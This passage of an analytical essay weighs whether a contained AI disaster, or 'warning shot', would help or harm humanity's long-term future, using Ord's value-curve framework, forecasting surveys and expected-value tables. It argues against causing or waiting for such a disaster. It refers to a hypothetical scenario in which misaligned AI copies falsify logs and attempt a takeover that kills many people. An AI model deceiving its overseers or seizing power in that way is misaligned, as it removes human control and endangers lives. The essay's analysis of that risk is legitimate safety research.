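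Even that leaves more than one possible comparison. If the copies in the takeover example had not attacked early, the engineer might have caught them quietly, or they might have gone on preparing and won. Compared with the first outcome, the attempt killed forty thousand people and drew some extra attention, but compared with the second, it saved humanity's future.

Forecasters' answers can mix the two effects. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked AI experts how certain events would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The estimates averaged 17%. They rose 1.9-fold if, by 2030, AI systems had seriously restricted people's rights in some country, for instance by keeping 5% of its citizens from voting. They rose 1.4-fold if, by 2050, developers had to disable an expensive AI that had sought power. A commenter on the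 Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising, because a warning might also spur people to act and so lower the risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that the experts might expect a poor response to that kind of event. It added that a similar group of worried experts in another of its studies would have lowered their estimates after a series of deadly or very costly incidents. Sceptics in that study would have raised theirs from 0.10% to 0.25%, according to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*.

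The two groups need not disagree about the response. The table applies the same assumptions as before to three people with different starting beliefs.

| Chance that safety is hard, before the attempt | Risk of permanent catastrophe before | After the attempt, with no response | After a response that cuts the risk by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| 40% | 24% | 46% | 31% |
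| 95% | 57% | 59% | 40% |

The sceptic learns so much from the attempt that their estimate rises despite the response. The response lowers the estimate of someone who was already convinced, because they learn almost nothing from the attempt that would offset it.

A failed attempt is weaker evidence if the most dangerous systems are good at waiting. If the chance of seeing a failed attempt in the hard case were 15% instead of 50%, seeing one would raise the estimate only from 40% to 50%.

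### Four ways to change the curve

Comparing a disaster's many effects requires a common measure. Ord describes four idealised changes to the curve of humanity's value over time. An advancement brings every later stage of progress forward by the same number of years, and a speed-up makes progress permanently faster. A gain adds a fixed amount of value to every year, while an enhancement multiplies every year's value by a fixed factor. Disasters mostly cause the opposites, which he calls delays, slow-downs, losses and diminutions.

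In the formulas, v₀ is the value of the present year, v₁ is the value of humanity's final year, v̄ is the average value per year, and τ is the number of years left. The formulas for advancements and speed-ups are approximations for small changes.

| Change | New curve | Added value if humanity's end date is fixed | Added value if the end date moves too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement by d years | v(t + d) | (v₁ − v₀)d | −v₀d |
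| Speed-up by a factor s | v(st) | (v₁ − v̄)(1 − 1/s)τ | −v̄(1 − 1/s)τ |
| Gain of g per year | v(t) + g | gτ | Does not apply |
| Enhancement by a factor k | k × v(t) | (k − 1)v̄τ | Does not apply |

If AI companies, universities and governments all lost a year, that would be a delay, or negative advancement. Deaths and lost output are a temporary loss if population and the economy eventually return to where they would have been. The extinction of a species could be a permanent loss. If a disaster left people with worse values that became locked in, every later year would be worth proportionally less, which is a diminution, or negative enhancement.

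Suppose humanity lasts a million years, with v₀ = 1, v̄ = 10 and v₁ = 12, so that the whole future is worth 10 million. A one-year delay reduces that total by 11 if the end date is fixed, and a permanent loss of 0.01 a year reduces it by 10,000. The bad decade from the earlier comparison reduces it by about 5, and the lasting 1% fall reduces it by 100,000.

Few effects are permanent, though. Ord warns that many apparent enhancements would have happened later anyway, and the same is true of harm. If distrust of foreigners was going to spread within ten years anyway, a disaster that spread it now would add at most ten years of distrust.

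### What a delay is worth

Ord shows in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that if life is improving, whether a delay is bad depends on how humanity ends. If the end comes on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, a year's delay adds a year like the present and removes one like the last. If the present year is worth 1 and the last is worth 12, that is a net loss of 11. But if humanity ends because it invents something fatal, the delay postpones the invention too, so people get everything they would have had plus an extra year like the present, a gain of 1.

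Ord compares advancing progress in this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song. A delay is like playing an early track twice.

Nobody knows which kind of ending to expect. Ord notes that if humanity's final years would be ten times as good as the present, advancing progress is worthwhile on average as long as the chance of a fixed end date exceeds 10%. A delay is therefore worthwhile in itself only if there is more than a 90% chance that the end date moves with it. The extra year also adds a slight risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes. Ord puts natural extinction risk below 1 in 1,000 per century, or less than 1 in 100,000 for one year.

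How people use the year matters far more than the delay itself. Losing 11 out of 10 million reduces the future's value by about a millionth. Using the year to cut the risk of permanent catastrophe from 25% to 24% would raise the future's expected value by 1.3%, roughly 12,000 times as much.

Disasters also rarely delay everything equally. Ord suspects it may be better to advance moral and institutional progress relative to technology than to advance all progress together. A disaster that stopped the training of more capable AI for a year, while safety research and diplomacy continued, would shift the balance in that direction. The grid failure would be closer to an equal delay, because it would hold up laboratories, parliaments and AI companies. The worst combination would be a secret military AI project in a country whose courts and elections had stopped working.

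### The break-even rule

Reducing the risk of permanent catastrophe multiplies the expected value of the whole future, much as an enhancement does. We can therefore weigh it directly against a fall in how good the surviving future would be. If r is the risk of permanent catastrophe, and v is now the value of the whole future if people avoid one, the expected value is

(1 − r)v.

In the three-outcome model, the starting values r = 25% and v = 60 give an expected value of 45. Suppose a disaster frightens people into cutting r to 15%. The expected value stays at 45 if v falls to about 52.9, because 0.85 × 52.9 ≈ 45. A fall of about 12% in the value of surviving would therefore cancel the gain in safety, and a larger fall would leave the long-run future worse on balance.

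The break-even point depends heavily on how dangerous things were to begin with.

| Risk before and after the disaster | Fall in v that cancels the improvement |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 50% |
| 50% to 40% | 17% |
| 25% to 15% | 12% |
| 10% to 0% | 10% |

If the risk of losing humanity's future is 90%, cutting it by ten percentage points doubles the chance of survival, so the cut would be acceptable even if it made the future half as good. If the risk is 10%, people would probably have survived anyway, so a much smaller loss in the future's quality would cancel the benefit of the same cut.

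The rule counts a permanent catastrophe as worth nothing. If the AI systems that took over would build a future worth 25, avoiding a takeover would matter less, and a fall in v of only 7% would cancel the benefit of cutting the risk from 25% to 15%.

For the takeover example, a reasonable central guess is that the risk falls from 25% to 20% and v falls by 6%, mainly because leaders might keep their emergency powers. That gives 45.1, almost the same as before. A strong response that cut the risk to 15% and lowered v by 2% would give 50. If the risk stayed at 25% and v fell by 15%, the result would be 38. So the net effect could easily go either way. The grid failure is more likely to be slightly harmful, since it would damage trust and institutions without giving people much reason to guard against misaligned AI. These figures cover only the long run and leave out the people who died.

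### Humanity's best hope, or damage to the future?

Some people think a disaster may be the only thing that could save humanity. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world* that one AI company's chief executive had privately called such a disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* makes the same point using its author's blood test. The author already knew a bad diet was risky but changed it only after seeing the results.

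MacAskill instead emphasises the damage that disasters could do by weakening democracies and making culture worse. In the Forethought essay on practical steps, he adds that for many risks, a disaster short of extinction is far more likely than extinction. If such a disaster were ten times as likely as extinction and lowered the value of the future by 10%, the two would matter about equally in expectation. He concludes that it is not obvious that people who care about the long run should concentrate on extinction.

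The two sides could agree on all of a disaster's effects and still disagree about whether it helps. Suppose both expect it to cut the risk by a quarter and lower v by a tenth. The expected value then rises from 12 to 21.6 for someone who puts the initial risk at 80%, but falls from 54 to 50 for someone who puts it at 10%. Much of the disagreement about warning shots may therefore come from disagreement about how hard it is to make AI safe.

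They also disagree about the response. In Tan's race model, warning shots have little effect by themselves. Tan also cites work by Growiec and Prettner in which people who recognise a larger threat to humanity become more impatient, and so less willing to make sacrifices to reduce it. Anyone who is hopeful has to believe that governments would respond better than this.

The net effect also depends on how long the damage lasts, since distrust that fades before lock-in barely lowers v, and on what would have happened without the disaster. If governments were going to limit dangerous AI within a few years anyway, a disaster could only make those limits come sooner. MacAskill's position seems stronger for most contained disasters, because most would resemble the grid failure more than a takeover attempt. The hopeful position is strongest for a failed takeover attempt in a world that is already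 heading for a successful one.

### Why nobody should cause, permit or wait for one

It would be wrong to cause a disaster even if it would probably help in the long run, because the deaths would be certain and the benefit speculative. Ord's framework deals only with value and leaves out moral rules such as the one against killing innocent people, so a favourable result under it would not be enough to justify causing a disaster.

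The expected net effect is also worse when someone chooses to risk a disaster, because nobody can guarantee that it will stay contained. In the three-outcome model, a good response raises the expected value from 45 to 55 and a poor one lowers it to 37, so a contained disaster helps if the chance of a good response is above 44%. If there is a 10% chance that the disaster becomes a permanent catastrophe, valued at 0, the threshold rises to 72%. At 20%, even a guaranteed good response is not enough, since the expected value is 0.8 × 55 = 44, which is below the original 45.

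Someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed could still estimate that acting would do more good than harm. But many people might make such estimates, and whoever acted would probably be the person who most overestimated the benefit. If investigators found out, the public would blame people who worry about AI, and legislators would have a good reason to ignore those people.

Permitting a disaster is a more realistic temptation. The engineer in the takeover example might have been tempted to let the copies carry on for another week, until nobody could deny what they were doing. But the copies' plans and falsified logs show that the AI is misaligned, and the engineer could publish them without anyone dying. Deaths would draw more attention to the problem but add little to that evidence.

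These incidents might not even draw useful attention. In *the myth of ai warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines a misaligned AI killing several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have moved on, and some of the rest are debating whether doctors should have kept such patients alive.

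Waiting for a disaster is a poor plan, though it may look more innocent. On the figures at the start of this section, there is only a 50% chance that people will see a failed attempt if AI safety is hard. A government that waited for one would do nothing in half of the worlds where action was most needed. In some of the others, the warning would come too late. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that better governance might instead come gradually, through changes in public debate and imperfect laws that legislators improve over time.

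People have changed their minds about AI without a disaster. Elmore's warning shot was ChatGPT, which harmed nobody but convinced her to leave her job in another field. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of disagreements about AI risk, six of the worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of them cited the greater attention policymakers and the public were paying to the danger after OpenAI released GPT-4.

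Governments also have their own reasons to slow down. MacAskill argues that few leaders would want an economy that doubles every six months, because they might lose power. He suggests that the United States and China could each limit how many chips or power stations they build in a year, as long as the other kept to its limit. He admits that progress in software would be much harder to slow. But these limits require no deaths, and officials can begin testing them now.

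Elmore calls it callous to hope for a disaster. It would be, while safer ways of persuading people remained, and an AI company's chief executive has more of those than most people. But it is not callous to prefer a contained disaster to a permanent one, or to predict that a disaster would change minds. A commenter on Elmore's post suggests hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", which resemble Kingdon's policy windows and can open without a disaster. Until one opens, the commenter recommends building relationships with officials and protecting one's credibility.
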